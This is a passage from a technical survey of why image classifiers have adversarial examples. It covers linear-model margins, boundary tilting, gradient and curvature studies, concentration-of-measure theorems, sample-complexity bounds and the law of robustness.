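$$\frac{|w\cdot x+b|}{\|w\|_2}$$

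to reach the boundary, which is the perpendicular distance from $x$ to it. The robust accuracy of a linear classifier is then the share of test inputs whose margin exceeds $\varepsilon\|w\|_1$ or $\varepsilon\|w\|_2$, depending on the norm. Both formulas ignore the legal range of pixel values. A pixel that is already at 0 can't go lower, so the true damage to an image can be somewhat smaller.

Suppose a linear model has 784 inputs, every weight has size 0.05, and $\varepsilon$ is 0.1. The worst-case shift in the score is $784 \times 0.05 \times 0.1 = 3.92$. If the attacker instead changes every input by 0.1 with a random sign, the contributions mostly cancel, and the typical shift is $\sqrt{784}\times 0.05\times 0.1 = 0.14$. In logistic regression, a score of 3 means a probability of 95%. Random signs typically move that probability by less than one percentage point, while the worst-case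 perturbation lowers it to 28% and changes the prediction.

Goodfellow and colleagues tested a logistic regression model that classified MNIST digits as 3s or 7s. Its error rate was 1.6% on clean images and 99% on adversarial images with a max-norm perturbation budget of 0.25.

### Adversarial training of a linear model

The formula also simplifies adversarial training, because the defender can write the worst case directly into the loss. For logistic regression, replacing the margin by its worst value gives

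$$\log\!\Big(1+\exp\big(-[\,y f(x)-\varepsilon\|w\|_1]\big)\Big).$$

Goodfellow and colleagues derived this loss but misplaced the label $y$, which gives the penalty the wrong sign for negative examples. Galloway, Tanay and Taylor (2018) pointed out the error in *Adversarial Training Versus Weight Decay*. Ribeiro, Bach and colleagues (2023), in *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression*, prove a version for any norm and any convex loss that never rises as the margin grows. With the hinge loss, a training point therefore contributes until its margin reaches $1+\varepsilon\|w\|_1$ instead of 1.

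Ordinary $L_1$ regularisation adds $\lambda\|w\|_1$ outside the loss, so the penalty's derivative with respect to $\|w\|_1$ is always $\lambda$. In adversarial training the penalty is inside the logarithm. With the clean margin held fixed, the derivative of each example's loss with respect to $\|w\|_1$ is $\varepsilon p$, where $p$ is the probability that the model assigns to the wrong class on the perturbed input. In the example above, $p$ is 0.72 for a training point with a clean margin of 3, and 0.002 for one with a clean margin of 10.

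Goodfellow and colleagues concluded that the adversarial penalty can gradually disappear once a model is confident enough, while an $L_1$ penalty continues to apply. They found $L_1$ regularisation of little use in a network, where a coefficient of 0.0025 on the first layer left the training error above 5% and smaller coefficients had no regularising benefit.

Galloway and colleagues dispute that the penalty fades. They found that when a model is trained on 3s and 7s at $\varepsilon = 0.25$, most training points stay in the region where the loss is nearly linear, so the penalty acts much like an $L_1$ penalty for most of training. The two positions are compatible, because Goodfellow and colleagues said that the penalty might not fade in a model that underfits. It fades only if the classes are far enough apart relative to $\varepsilon$, and these digits are too close together at 0.25.

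Galloway and colleagues also regularised the logistic regression model itself, a comparison that the 2014 paper lacked. The first row below is the 2014 result.

| Training | Clean error | Error at $\varepsilon = 0.25$ |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 1.6% | 99% |
| $L_2$ penalty of 0.05, starting from the difference of the average digits | 4% | 59% |
| $L_2$ penalty of 3.25 | about 4% | 64% |
| $L_1$ penalty of 3.25 | about 4% | 43% |
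| Adversarial training at 0.25 | about 4% | about 29% |

These results contradict Goodfellow and colleagues' conclusion that linear models lack the capacity to resist adversarial perturbations, and that only models with a hidden layer should get adversarial training. Here a linear model's robust accuracy rose from 1% to about 71%, while its clean accuracy fell by about 2.4 points.

Galloway and colleagues still prefer the $L_2$ penalty, because adversarial training concentrated the weights on a few pixels. Changing a small number of pixels with extreme weights reduced the adversarially trained model's accuracy to chance, while the undefended model withstood this attack. The linear formula explains the difference, since an attacker who may change $k$ pixels, each by at most 1, can shift the score by at most the sum of the $k$ largest absolute weights. Concentrating the weights makes this sum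 a larger share of $\|w\|_1$, so a small $\|w\|_1$ does not rule out a successful attack on a few pixels.

For linear regression, Ribeiro and colleagues characterise the solution more fully. The worst-case squared error on a training point is $(|y - w\cdot x| + \varepsilon\|w\|_*)^2$, where $\|w\|_*$ is the $L_1$ norm for a max-norm attacker and the Euclidean norm for a Euclidean one. With a Euclidean attacker, a single training point with $y = 1$ and $\|x\|_2 = 1$, and weights $w = \alpha x$, training minimises $|1-\alpha| + \varepsilon|\alpha|$. If the attack budget $\varepsilon$ is below 1, the best $\alpha$ is 1, so the model fits the label perfectly and the budget does not affect the solution. If $\varepsilon$ is above 1, the best $\alpha$ is 0. Ridge regression with penalty $\lambda$ would instead shrink $\alpha$ smoothly, to $1/(1+\lambda)$.

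The same thing happens in general when a model has more parameters than training points. If the perturbation budget is below a threshold computable from the data, adversarial training gives exactly the interpolating solution with the smallest $\|w\|_*$, so it adds no robustness beyond what that solution already has.

### The argument that networks are too linear

Goodfellow and colleagues began by noting that most digital images store 8 bits per pixel and so discard differences smaller than 1/255 of the range. A classifier should ignore changes of that size, but a linear score adds them up. If each pixel changes by at most $\varepsilon$, a linear score with $n$ inputs and weights of average magnitude $m$ can shift by as much as $\varepsilon m n$, which grows with $n$.

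They then conjectured that deep networks behave linearly enough to fail in the same way. People design networks to be easy to train, which favours units that are linear or nearly so. A rectified unit is linear on each side of zero, a maxout unit outputs the largest of several linear functions, and practitioners tune sigmoid networks to spend most of their time where the sigmoid is almost straight. If the conjecture is right, a single gradient-sign step, which treats the loss as linear, should be enough to fool a network. They found that it was:

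| Model | Data | $\varepsilon$ | Error | Mean confidence when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax classifier (linear) | MNIST | 0.25 | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| Maxout network | MNIST | 0.25 | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| Convolutional maxout network | CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs) | 0.1 | 87.15% | 96.6% |

A budget of 0.25 is large for MNIST. It allows a perturbation with a Euclidean norm of 7, about four times the average distortion that fooled the weakly regularised linear model of Szegedy and colleagues. Goodfellow and colleagues defend it by arguing that MNIST pixels are nearly all either ink or blank, and that people can still read the altered digits.

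As further evidence, they moved a digit steadily along the gradient-sign direction and found that the network's class scores changed piecewise linearly and the misclassification persisted over a wide range of $\varepsilon$. Adversarial examples therefore fill broad regions, which counts against the "pockets" that Szegedy and colleagues had suggested.

To explain why adversarial examples transfer between models, Goodfellow and colleagues conjectured that networks resemble the linear classifier that the same training data would produce. They tested a softmax classifier and a less linear model, an RBF network, on adversarial images made for a maxout network. When the softmax classifier and the maxout network were both wrong, they chose the same class 84.6% of the time. The corresponding figure for the RBF network and the maxout network was 54.3%.

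They also compared adversarial training with training on random noise. The maxout network had an error rate of 86.2% under attack when it was trained with 0.25 added to each pixel with a random sign, and 17.9% after adversarial training. The linear calculation predicts this contrast, since random signs rarely line up with the weights. But the 17.9% was measured with the same one-step attack used in training. *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization* (Qin, Martens and Gowal, 2019) notes that models trained against weak attacks tend to break down under stronger ones.

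The success of one-step attacks shows that a linear approximation is good enough to find a network's errors. But linearity need not be the cause of those errors, because a gradient step can also succeed on a curved function if a boundary is close and the gradient points roughly towards it.

### Three objections

In *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, Tanay and Griffin (2016) challenge the argument even for linear models. They point out that the clean score $w\cdot x$ is also a sum of $n$ terms. If the number of pixels increases while the weights and pixel values keep the same distribution, the score and the worst shift both grow in proportion to $n$, so their ratio stays the same. If training instead shrinks the weights so that the score doesn't grow, the worst shift doesn't grow either.

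To test this, they enlarged the MNIST 3s and 7s from 28 by 28 pixels to 200 by 200, added a little noise, and trained a linear SVM at each size. Both models had an error rate of 2.7%. To make the models misclassify 99% of the test digits, the images had to be changed by a Euclidean distance of 4.6 at the small size and 31 at the large size. Both are a root-mean-square change of about 0.16 per pixel, so having fifty times as many pixels did not make the model easier to fool.

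Tanay and Griffin also constructed a problem on which a linear classifier has no adversarial examples. Each image is 100 by 100 pixels. The left half is random noise, and the right half is black for one class and white for the other. A linear SVM learns weights near zero on the left and equal weights on the right. If each of the 5,000 right-hand pixels has weight $c$, every image has a margin of $2{,}500c$, and changing each pixel by at most $\varepsilon$ shifts the classifier's score by at most $5{,}000c\,\varepsilon$. The attacker therefore needs $\varepsilon = 0.5$, which turns the right half mid-grey and leaves the image halfway between the classes for a person too. The problem is artificial, as Tanay and Griffin concede, but it refutes the claim that linear behaviour in high dimensions is sufficient for adversarial examples. It does not refute the weaker claim that a linear model can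 have them.

Their remaining objection is that the perturbations look different in linear models and deep networks. For a linear model on MNIST, the perturbation is easy to see and resembles the average 3 minus the average 7, whereas for GoogLeNet, a deep network for photographs, it is invisible and looks like fine-grained noise. Goodfellow and colleagues described the MNIST perturbation as unrecognisable, but Galloway and colleagues attribute this partly to plotting only the sign of each weight, which gives faint border pixels the same prominence as strong central ones.

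The perturbations do look different, but this comparison changes both the model and the data. When Szegedy and colleagues compared models on MNIST alone, a weakly regularised linear model and two sigmoid networks failed at nearly the same distortion. The larger perturbations on MNIST may therefore be due more to the digits than to linearity.

### A tilted boundary

Tanay and Griffin base their own explanation on the fact that images of a given kind occupy only a small part of the space of possible images and hardly vary in many directions, such as the brightness of a corner pixel in MNIST. A boundary can separate the classes well where the data lie and still tilt so far that it passes close to every image. A small change to an image in one of these directions can then move it across the boundary.

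A two-dimensional example shows how training can produce such a tilt. Its design comes from *A New Angle on L2 Regularization* (Tanay and Griffin, 2018), a later essay by the same two researchers, but the numbers are added here. Each input has coordinates $(u, v)$. In one class, $u$ is spread evenly from −1.8 to −0.2, and in the other from 0.2 to 1.8. In both classes, $v$ is always 0. An SVM that must classify every training point with a margin of at least 1 learns the score $5u$. Its boundary is the vertical line $u = 0$, and the average distance from the data to the boundary is 1.

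Adding one noisy point at $(1, -0.1)$ with the label of the left-hand class changes the SVM's solution to $5u + 60v$, which still fits every point. The ordinary points all have $v = 0$, so their scores do not change, but the boundary tilts by 85 degrees and the average distance to it drops from 1 to 0.083. To fool the classifier at $(1, 0)$, an attacker previously had to move $u$ to 0, but can now leave $u$ alone and lower $v$ by slightly more than 0.083.

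The tilt requires large weights, so regularisation can prevent it. Tilting the boundary raises the squared norm of the weights from 25 to 3,625. Keeping it upright gives a hinge loss of 6 on the noisy point but reduces the penalty by $3{,}600\lambda$. The upright boundary therefore has a lower SVM objective than the tilted one when $\lambda$ exceeds 1/600.

Tanay and Griffin prove a general relation for two classes of equal size. If $i$ and $j$ are the class averages, or centroids, and $\theta$ is the angle between $w$ and the line joining them, then the average signed distance to the boundary, counting misclassified points as negative, is

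$$d_{\text{adv}} = \tfrac12\,\|j-i\|\cos\theta.$$

The distance is largest when $\theta = 0$, which is the direction of the nearest-centroid classifier. This model assigns each input to the class with the closer average. Strong $L_2$ regularisation pushes an SVM or logistic regression towards this direction because it keeps $\|w\|$ small. The loss is then nearly linear over the whole training set, so training maximises the average distance. If $\|w\|$ is large, only the misclassified points matter, and training tilts the boundary to fit them.

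A boundary can sometimes be tilted a long way with very little loss of accuracy. For Gaussian data with variance 1 in one direction and one millionth in the other, tilting the boundary from 9 to 81 degrees changes only 0.2% of the predictions. If the centroids differ only in the first direction, the same tilt also cuts the average distance from the data to the boundary to about a sixth. If the data do not vary at all in some direction, the tilt changes no predictions on the data and can bring the boundary arbitrarily close to them. These results are theorems, but they show only that tilted boundaries exist, and whether training finds them is an empirical question.

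Tanay and Griffin trained a linear SVM to separate 3s from 7s. As they weakened the regularisation, the angle between its weight vector and the nearest-centroid direction rose from about 4 to 83 degrees. The weights looked more like noise, and the adversarial images moved closer to the originals. Test error was lowest at an intermediate level of regularisation.

They also returned to the black-and-white problem and replaced 5% of the images with pure noise. An SVM forced to fit these images tilted by 87 degrees, and its adversarial perturbations were barely visible and fine-grained, like those for GoogLeNet. This weakens their own objection about appearance, since a linear model that tilts far enough can have perturbations like a deep network's.

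Tanay and Griffin attribute strong tilts to overfitting, but one of their own experiments fits this explanation poorly. When they rescaled each pixel to equal variance before training, the SVM's test error fell to 1.2%, so it was not overfitted by the usual measure, yet its tilt in the original pixel space was about 86 degrees. Rescaling had magnified pixels that hardly vary, so a penalty on the rescaled weights no longer discouraged tilting towards them. Regularisation therefore protects a linear model only if it penalises the weights in the space where the attacker perturbs the input. Wang (2021), in *Adversarial Examples in Simpler Settings*, found theoretical evidence that clean and robust accuracy are more likely than not to conflict in linear and kernel classifiers.

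The tilting account of deep networks began as a conjecture by analogy, with little direct evidence. In 2018, Tanay and Griffin trained two copies of LeNet, a small convolutional network, on MNIST, one with weak weight decay and one with strong. Strong weight decay lowered the test error from 1.6% to 1.2%. It also made the adversarial perturbations larger and easier to interpret, though they showed perturbations for only one image of each digit. They reported that, in their experience, weight decay helps less as models become more nonlinear. *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) conjectures that adversarial training works by removing the tilt. *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition* (2020), a survey, lists both the linear and tilting accounts and reports that no explanation is universally accepted.

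### Gradient size, curvature and input dimension in networks

The damage, $\varepsilon\|w\|_1$, grows with the size of the weights. A linear function with small enough weights resists attack, so linearity alone can't explain the vulnerability. For a network, the quantity that corresponds to the size of the weights is the size of the gradient of the loss with respect to the input.

*First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues, 2018) tested how much of a network's adversarial vulnerability can be explained by the size of its gradients. They trained convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 with several kinds of gradient penalty and adversarial training, at many strengths. Networks with the same average gradient norm were about equally vulnerable, whatever the training method. This is good evidence that the linear part of the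 loss accounts for most of the vulnerability, but only for very small perturbations. Theirs were limited to 0.5% of the pixel range, about a sixth of the 8/255 commonly used on CIFAR-10.

Research on curvature counts more directly against the phrase "too linear", because robust networks in two studies were more linear near the data than ordinary ones. If linearity made networks vulnerable, robust networks should be more curved, and Goodfellow and colleagues expected a trade-off between models that are linear enough to train easily and models that use nonlinear effects to resist attack. *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2018) found that adversarial training greatly reduced the curvature of the loss around the data, and that penalising curvature directly gave about as much robustness as adversarial training. Qin and colleagues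 trained networks to have a nearly linear loss around each training image and reached 47% robust accuracy on ImageNet under a strong attack with a budget of 4/255, which was better than any earlier result.

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues also corrected the claim about dimension. Networks are usually initialised with random weights of typical size proportional to $1/\sqrt d$ for a layer with $d$ inputs, so that the signal neither explodes nor vanishes. With $d$ such weights, $\varepsilon\|w\|_1$ grows like $\varepsilon\sqrt d$, not $\varepsilon d$. They proved that the same rate holds for a broad class of networks with rectified units, almost regardless of architecture. The proof applies only at random initialisation and does not cover networks with residual connections.

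For trained networks, the evidence comes from experiments on CIFAR-10 images enlarged from 32 to 64, 128 and 256 pixels per side by copying pixels, with a similar network trained at each size. The $L_1$ norm of the gradient still grew in proportion to $\sqrt d$, and the networks became more vulnerable, while clean accuracy stayed the same. Stronger adversarial training weakened the dependence on dimension and eventually removed it.

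This seems to conflict with Tanay and Griffin's experiment, in which enlarging the images made a linear SVM no more vulnerable. The most likely explanation is that linear SVMs and networks have different weights in directions in which the data have no component. By the representer theorem, the weights of a linear SVM are a weighted sum of training images, so they have no component in those directions either. A network starts with random weights in every direction, and training may leave some of them unchanged. Copying pixels to enlarge an image from 32 to 256 pixels per side creates many such directions, because only 3,072 of the new image's 196,608 inputs can vary independently.

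Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, prove that this happens in a simple case. They consider a network with one hidden layer of $m$ rectified units, whose $d$-dimensional training data lie in a flat subspace that leaves $\ell$ directions unused. Gradient descent changes the first-layer weights only within the subspace, so their random components outside it stay as they were. (The second layer is fixed.) If $k$ of the units are active at an input, then with high probability the gradient in the unused directions is at least

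$$\sqrt{\frac{k\,\ell}{2\,m\,d}}.$$

If half the units are active and four fifths of the directions are unused, the bound is 0.45 regardless of the number of training examples. This resembles the tilting account because the network is sensitive in directions where the data do not vary. But here the sensitivity comes from random initial weights that remain after training, and it does not require a noisy training point. Starting from smaller weights or adding an $L_2$ penalty reduces it.

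A large gradient does not guarantee an adversarial example, because the gradient may change a short distance away. Melamed and colleagues prove that small adversarial perturbations exist, but only if $\ell \ge 32(m-1)\log(m^2 d)$. With 784 inputs, no network with more than three hidden units can meet this condition. Real images also fit only approximately in a flat subspace. In MNIST, 153 of the 784 dimensions account for 95% of the variance, and the remaining 5% lies in the other directions, so training can still change the weights in those directions.

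## Theorems that apply to any classifier

In the explanations so far, adversarial examples come from something in the model, such as large weights, a tilted boundary, or random weights that training leaves in place. Several theorems from 2018 onwards instead assume something about the data and apply to every classifier, including linear models, kernel machines and deep networks. If those assumptions held for real images, adversarial examples would be largely a property of the data, and changing the model could do little to prevent them.

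### Why most points on a high-dimensional sphere are close to an error

The squared coordinates of a random point on a sphere of radius 1 in $n$ dimensions add up to 1, so each coordinate has a typical size of $1/\sqrt n$. When $n$ is large, nearly the whole surface therefore lies in a thin band around the equator, where the first coordinate is close to 0. The same is true whichever direction one calls "up". Mathematicians call this concentration of measure.

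Now suppose that a classifier is wrong on 1% of the sphere, and that its errors form a cap around the north pole.

- **In 3 dimensions**, height is spread evenly between −1 and 1, so the cap starts at a height of 0.98. A point on the equator is 79 degrees from the nearest error.
- **In 500 dimensions**, height is roughly normally distributed with a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{500} = 0.045$. The top 1% starts 2.33 standard deviations up, at a height of 0.104. A point on the equator is 6 degrees from the nearest error, and 99% of all points are within 12 degrees of one.

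Errors need not form a cap, but no other arrangement keeps them further from the rest of the sphere. This is the isoperimetric inequality: among all sets that cover a given share of the surface, a cap has the fewest points within any given distance of it. For an error rate $\mu$, the average distance from a random point to the nearest error is therefore at most about

$$\frac{\Phi^{-1}(1-\mu)}{\sqrt n},$$

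where $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. In 500 dimensions, an error rate of 1% gives 0.104. Cutting the error rate to one in a million only doubles the distance, to 0.21.

### Two concentric spheres

*Adversarial Spheres* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018) applies this argument to an artificial task. Each input is drawn uniformly from one of two concentric spheres, with radii 1 and 1.3, and its class is the sphere it lies on. The paper's theorem is the bound above for errors on the inner sphere.

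A network with two hidden layers, trained on 50 million points in 500 dimensions, made no mistakes on 20 million random test points. A search along the inner sphere with projected gradient descent still found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from random points. For comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points were 1.25 apart. For networks of three different designs, the average distance to the nearest error was close to the maximum that the theorem allows for their error rates.

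A simpler network with squared hidden units shows how such rare errors arise. Its decision boundary is an ellipsoid, which must lie between the two spheres along all 500 axes to classify every point correctly. After training on a million examples, the boundary was in the wrong place along 325 axes, yet the network made no mistakes on 20 million random points. A random point has only a small coordinate along each axis, so the errors in the boundary's position average out. An attacker can cause a mistake by moving the point towards an axis where the boundary is in the wrong place.

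With unlimited training data, the same network learned a perfect boundary and had no adversarial examples. This is consistent with the theorem, which applies only to classifiers that make errors. On this task, a classifier can avoid all errors by checking whether the input's length is greater than 1.15. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) argues that another method gets a nearly perfect robust classifier from a modest amount of data. Under the theorem, adversarial examples are therefore a consequence of ordinary errors rather than inevitable, but why a classifier makes any errors remains unexplained.

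### Smooth generators and spread-out classes

Real images do not lie on spheres. Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, assume instead that a generator $g$ produces each image from a list $z$ of $d$ independent standard normal numbers, and that $g$ is smooth. In the simplest version, moving $z$ by a distance $t$ changes the image by at most $Lt$. If the classifier puts no more than half of the images in any one class, the share of images whose predicted class changes under some perturbation of size at most $\eta$ is at least

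$$1-\sqrt{\tfrac{\pi}{2}}\;e^{-(\eta/L)^2/2}.$$

At $\eta = 2L$ this is 83%. The proof uses the isoperimetric inequality for normal distributions, in which half-spaces (everything on one side of a flat boundary) replace caps. If a set contains half the probability, at least 97.7% lies within a distance of 2 of it, however large $d$ is. But the typical length of $z$ grows like $\sqrt d$. If $L = 1$ and each image has about the same length as its $z$, a perturbation of length 2 is a fifth of an image's length when $d = 100$ and a fiftieth when $d = 10{,}000$.

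Fawzi and colleagues also prove a result about transfer. Suppose two classifiers disagree on at most a share $\delta$ of the images, and no class is too large. Then the share of images that have a perturbation changing both predictions is at least the share above minus $2\delta$. With 5% disagreement and $\eta = 2L$, this lower bound is 73%. The two classifiers can be of different kinds, such as a kernel machine and a deep network. The theorem only shows that a shared perturbation exists, so an attack on one model may find a different one.

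Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, do without a generator. They assume that the images of class $c$ have a probability density on the cube $[0,1]^n$ that never exceeds some number $U_c$, and that the classifier assigns at most half of the cube to class $c$. A random image from the class is then either misclassified or within a Euclidean distance $\varepsilon$ of a different prediction, with probability at least

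$$1-\frac{U_c\,e^{-2\pi\varepsilon^2}}{2\pi\varepsilon}.$$

If the class fills the cube evenly, $U_c = 1$, and a perturbation of size 1 is enough for 99.97% of images. This is small compared with the diagonal of an MNIST-sized cube, which is 28. But the result depends heavily on $U_c$. Suppose the class is uniform over a smaller cube, with each of the 784 pixels limited to half of its range. Then $U_c$ is $2^{784}$, or about $10^{236}$, and the theorem guarantees nothing until $\varepsilon$ reaches about 9.3, well above the 1.7 or so at which the weakly regularised linear model of Szegedy and colleagues failed.

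The theorem is also weak for the max norm, which most attack experiments use. The formula stays the same, but only values of $\varepsilon$ below 1 are of interest, and at $\varepsilon = 0.1$ the theorem gives no guarantee even for a class that fills the cube evenly. Shafahi and colleagues point out that some sets nearly match the bound, so a better proof would not improve it much.

*The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) restates the theorem and stresses that the probability approaches 1 as $n$ grows if the density stays bounded. Shafahi and colleagues doubt that the density does stay bounded. They prove that replacing every MNIST pixel by a $b \times b$ block of identical pixels multiplies both the image's Euclidean norm and the perturbation needed to fool every classifier by $b$. This agrees with Tanay and Griffin's experiment on enlarged digits.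 Ordinary networks became easier to fool as the digits grew, but adversarially trained ones behaved as the proof predicts. Shafahi and colleagues attribute vulnerability to the complexity of the images rather than their dimension, because CIFAR-10 photographs were far easier to perturb successfully than MNIST digits enlarged to almost the same number of pixels.

### What the theorems count as an adversarial example

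In the theorems of Fawzi and colleagues and of Shafahi and colleagues, any change of prediction counts as a successful attack. The correct labelling of images is itself a classifier, so the theorems apply to it too. Where their assumptions hold, most images are close to an image that really belongs to another class, and a model whose prediction changes between the two may be right. Gilmer and colleagues avoid this problem by measuring the distance to an actual error.

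Human vision is a good test of the assumptions. People seem to need much larger changes than networks do before they see a different object. Fawzi and colleagues accept that if human vision is robust, smooth generators with very many inputs cannot describe natural images. Human robustness is therefore evidence that the premise is false for natural images, although the mathematics is still sound.

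Their theorem also leaves most of the vulnerability they measured unexplained. For CIFAR-10, with a 100-input generator, it predicts that a quarter of the images have a successful perturbation of at most 10% of the image's norm. In the experiments, a perturbation of 0.02% was enough to change a standard network's classification, and 0.2% was enough for an adversarially trained one. The theorem therefore allows a classifier fifty times as robust as the adversarially trained network.

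### Measuring concentration in real images

In *Empirically Measuring Concentration*, Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019) studied how concentrated image datasets are. They define $h(\alpha,\varepsilon)$ as the smallest share of inputs that can lie within $\varepsilon$ of a set containing at least a share $\alpha$ of them. If a classifier has error rate $\alpha$, at least a share $h(\alpha,\varepsilon)$ of inputs must lie within $\varepsilon$ of an error. This bound holds for any data distribution, but its strength depends on how large $h$ is.

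To show that $h$ is small, it is enough to find one set that few other images are close to. Gilmer and colleagues had already done something similar for MNIST, finding a half-space that contains 1% of the digits and lies at an average Euclidean distance of 6.59 from a random digit. Their convolutional network had a similar error rate, 0.7%, but the average distance from a random digit to its errors was only 1.3.

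Mahloujifar and colleagues searched for such sets among combinations of boxes. In *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under $\ell_p$-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces*, Prescott, Zhang and Evans (2021) searched among half-spaces and found much better sets. The last two columns below give the share of test images that are in the best set found or within the budget of it.

| Images | Target size of set | Max-norm budget | Mahloujifar and colleagues | Prescott and colleagues |
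|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1% | 0.3 | 7.2% | 1.8% |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 5% | 0.3 | 17.5% | 8.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 5% | 8/255 | 18.1% | 6.3% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 5% | 0.01 | 10.2% | 5.6% |

For a classifier with a 5% error rate on CIFAR-10, concentration therefore makes vulnerability unavoidable on at most about 6.3% of images. Prescott and colleagues conclude that concentration is not the main cause of adversarial examples on these datasets. The result is strong evidence against concentration as an explanation for how trained networks behave.

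It is weaker evidence that robust classifiers are within reach, because nobody has shown that a learning algorithm could confine its errors to such a half-space. Zhang and Evans, who both worked on the earlier measurements, develop this objection in *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021). They consider two overlapping Gaussian clusters, one per class. The set with the fewest other points close to it lies on the far side of one cluster, away from the other class. Any sensible classifier gets those points right and makes its mistakes between the clusters.

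They therefore required the errors to fall on images whose labels people disagree about, as the errors of leading models tend to do. To identify these images, they used a version of the CIFAR-10 test set with labels from many people. This requirement lowered the estimated limit on robustness well below the earlier estimates. The new limit is more realistic, but it applies only to classifiers that err on ambiguous images.

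### When robust learning needs more data

A robust classifier may exist but be impossible to learn from the available data. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues proved this for a very simple case in their 2018 paper *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*. The label $y$ is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the input is $y\theta$ plus Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ in each of $d$ coordinates. The unknown vector $\theta$ has length $\sqrt d$, so its entries typically have size about 1. The standard deviation $\sigma$ may be as large as a small constant times $d^{1/4}$.

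A single training example is enough for high clean accuracy. Let $w = yx$, $d = 10{,}000$ and $\sigma = 5$, with every entry of $\theta$ equal to 1 or −1. On a new input, the average margin is about 10,000 and its standard deviation about 2,550, so the classifier errs on fewer than one in 10,000 inputs. But the weights are mostly noise, and $\|w\|_1$ is about 40,700. By the formula for linear models, an attacker with a max-norm budget of 0.25 can lower the margin by about 10,200, enough to fool the classifier on roughly half of inputs. Averaging four training examples halves the noise in the weights. The attacker can then lower the margin by only 5,400, and the error rate under attack falls to about 0.03%.

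When $\sigma$ grows like $d^{1/4}$, averaging about $\varepsilon^2\sqrt d$ examples gives a robust linear classifier. Schmidt and colleagues proved that no learning algorithm can do much better, even if it produces a kernel machine or a deep network. With fewer than a constant times $\varepsilon^2\sqrt d/\log d$ examples, the expected error under attack is almost one half.

In a second model of the data, every coordinate is +1 or −1 and agrees with $y\theta_j$ slightly more than half of the time. One example is again enough for high clean accuracy, and a linear classifier again needs on the order of $\sqrt d$ examples, up to logarithms, to resist the largest perturbation budgets that the theorem covers. But a classifier that first rounds each coordinate to +1 or −1 needs only one example, because rounding undoes every perturbation with a max norm below 1. The rest of this classifier is linear,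 so a single nonlinear step suited to the data is enough to avoid the larger sample requirement, without a deep network.

Experiments on images are consistent with these results. MNIST pixels are nearly all black or white, and adding a thresholding layer to a network greatly reduced the number of training images needed for robustness. Thresholding made no significant difference on CIFAR-10. An adversarially trained network fitted the CIFAR-10 training set perfectly even under attack, but its test accuracy was 87% on clean images and only 47% under attack. This gap is consistent with a shortage of data, although it does not prove that the Gaussian model describes photographs. Schmidt and colleagues say that real images may have less noise relative to the signal. The lower bound also assumes that the algorithm knows nothing about $\theta$ in advance, and prior knowledge about images could reduce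 the data needed.

### The law of robustness

*A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry* (Bubeck and Sellke, 2021) relates a model's robustness to its size. It measures robustness by the Lipschitz constant, the maximum rate at which a function's output changes with its input. If a score has Lipschitz constant $L$, a Euclidean perturbation of size $\varepsilon$ can shift it by at most $L\varepsilon$.

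Take $n$ training points in $d$ dimensions and a class of functions with $p$ parameters. The law makes three assumptions:

- The inputs come from a concentrated distribution, such as a sphere or a Gaussian, or from a mixture of a limited number of them.
- The labels are noisy, with an average variance of $\sigma^2 > 0$ given the input.
- The output varies smoothly with the parameters, whose size is at most polynomial in $n$ and $d$.

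Then, with high probability, every function in the class whose mean squared training error is below $\sigma^2$ by at least $s$ satisfies, up to constants and logarithms,

$$\mathrm{Lip}(f)\;\ge\;\frac{s}{\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}}.$$

The proof starts with a single function with Lipschitz constant $L$. On concentrated data, nearly all its values lie close to their average, so the probability that it fits $n$ random ±1 labels is about $e^{-nd/L^2}$. A class with $p$ parameters contains roughly $e^p$ functions that differ noticeably, again ignoring logarithms. One of them is likely to fit the labels only if $p$ is at least about $nd/L^2$, and rearranging this gives the law.

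About $n$ parameters are enough to fit $n$ noisy labels, but fitting them smoothly takes about $nd$, where $d$ is the number of inputs per example. For MNIST's 60,000 training images, $nd$ is about 47 million. The lower bound on the Lipschitz constant is 28 times as high for a model with 60,000 parameters as for one with 47 million. Bubeck and Sellke suggest replacing the number of pixels with a smaller effective dimension, which lowers the requirement to between 1 and 10 million parameters. They compare this range with the networks of Mądry and colleagues, which became robust at between 200,000 and 3 million parameters, but call the comparison highly speculative.

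The law applies only when the labels are noisy and the model's training error falls below the noise level, so stopping training at that level avoids it. If the labels are instead a smooth function of the input, a small model may fit them smoothly. The law also does not guarantee that a large model is smooth. A large Lipschitz constant means only that the function is steep somewhere. Bubeck and Sellke note that a function can interpolate the training data and still have an extremely small gradient on average, so the law does not show that most inputs have adversarial examples.

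A later paper, *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022), drops the requirement that the data be concentrated and finds that about $n$ parameters may then be enough. *Does Order Matter* (2026) reports that this line of work gives a lower bound of order $n^{1/d}$ for general bounded data. With 60,000 images of 784 pixels, $n^{1/d}$ is 1.01, so the bound hardly constrains anything. The same paper also reports an extension of the law from the squared loss to common classification losses.

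The law does cover kernel machines with smooth kernels and coefficients of moderate size, but it leaves room for smooth ones. A kernel machine with $n$ training points stores $n$ coefficients and also the $n$ points themselves, which makes $n(d+1)$ parameters. That is already enough. Bubeck and Sellke use a model of this form to show that their law is nearly the best possible:

$$f(x)=\sum_{i=1}^n y_i\,g(\|x-x_i\|),$$

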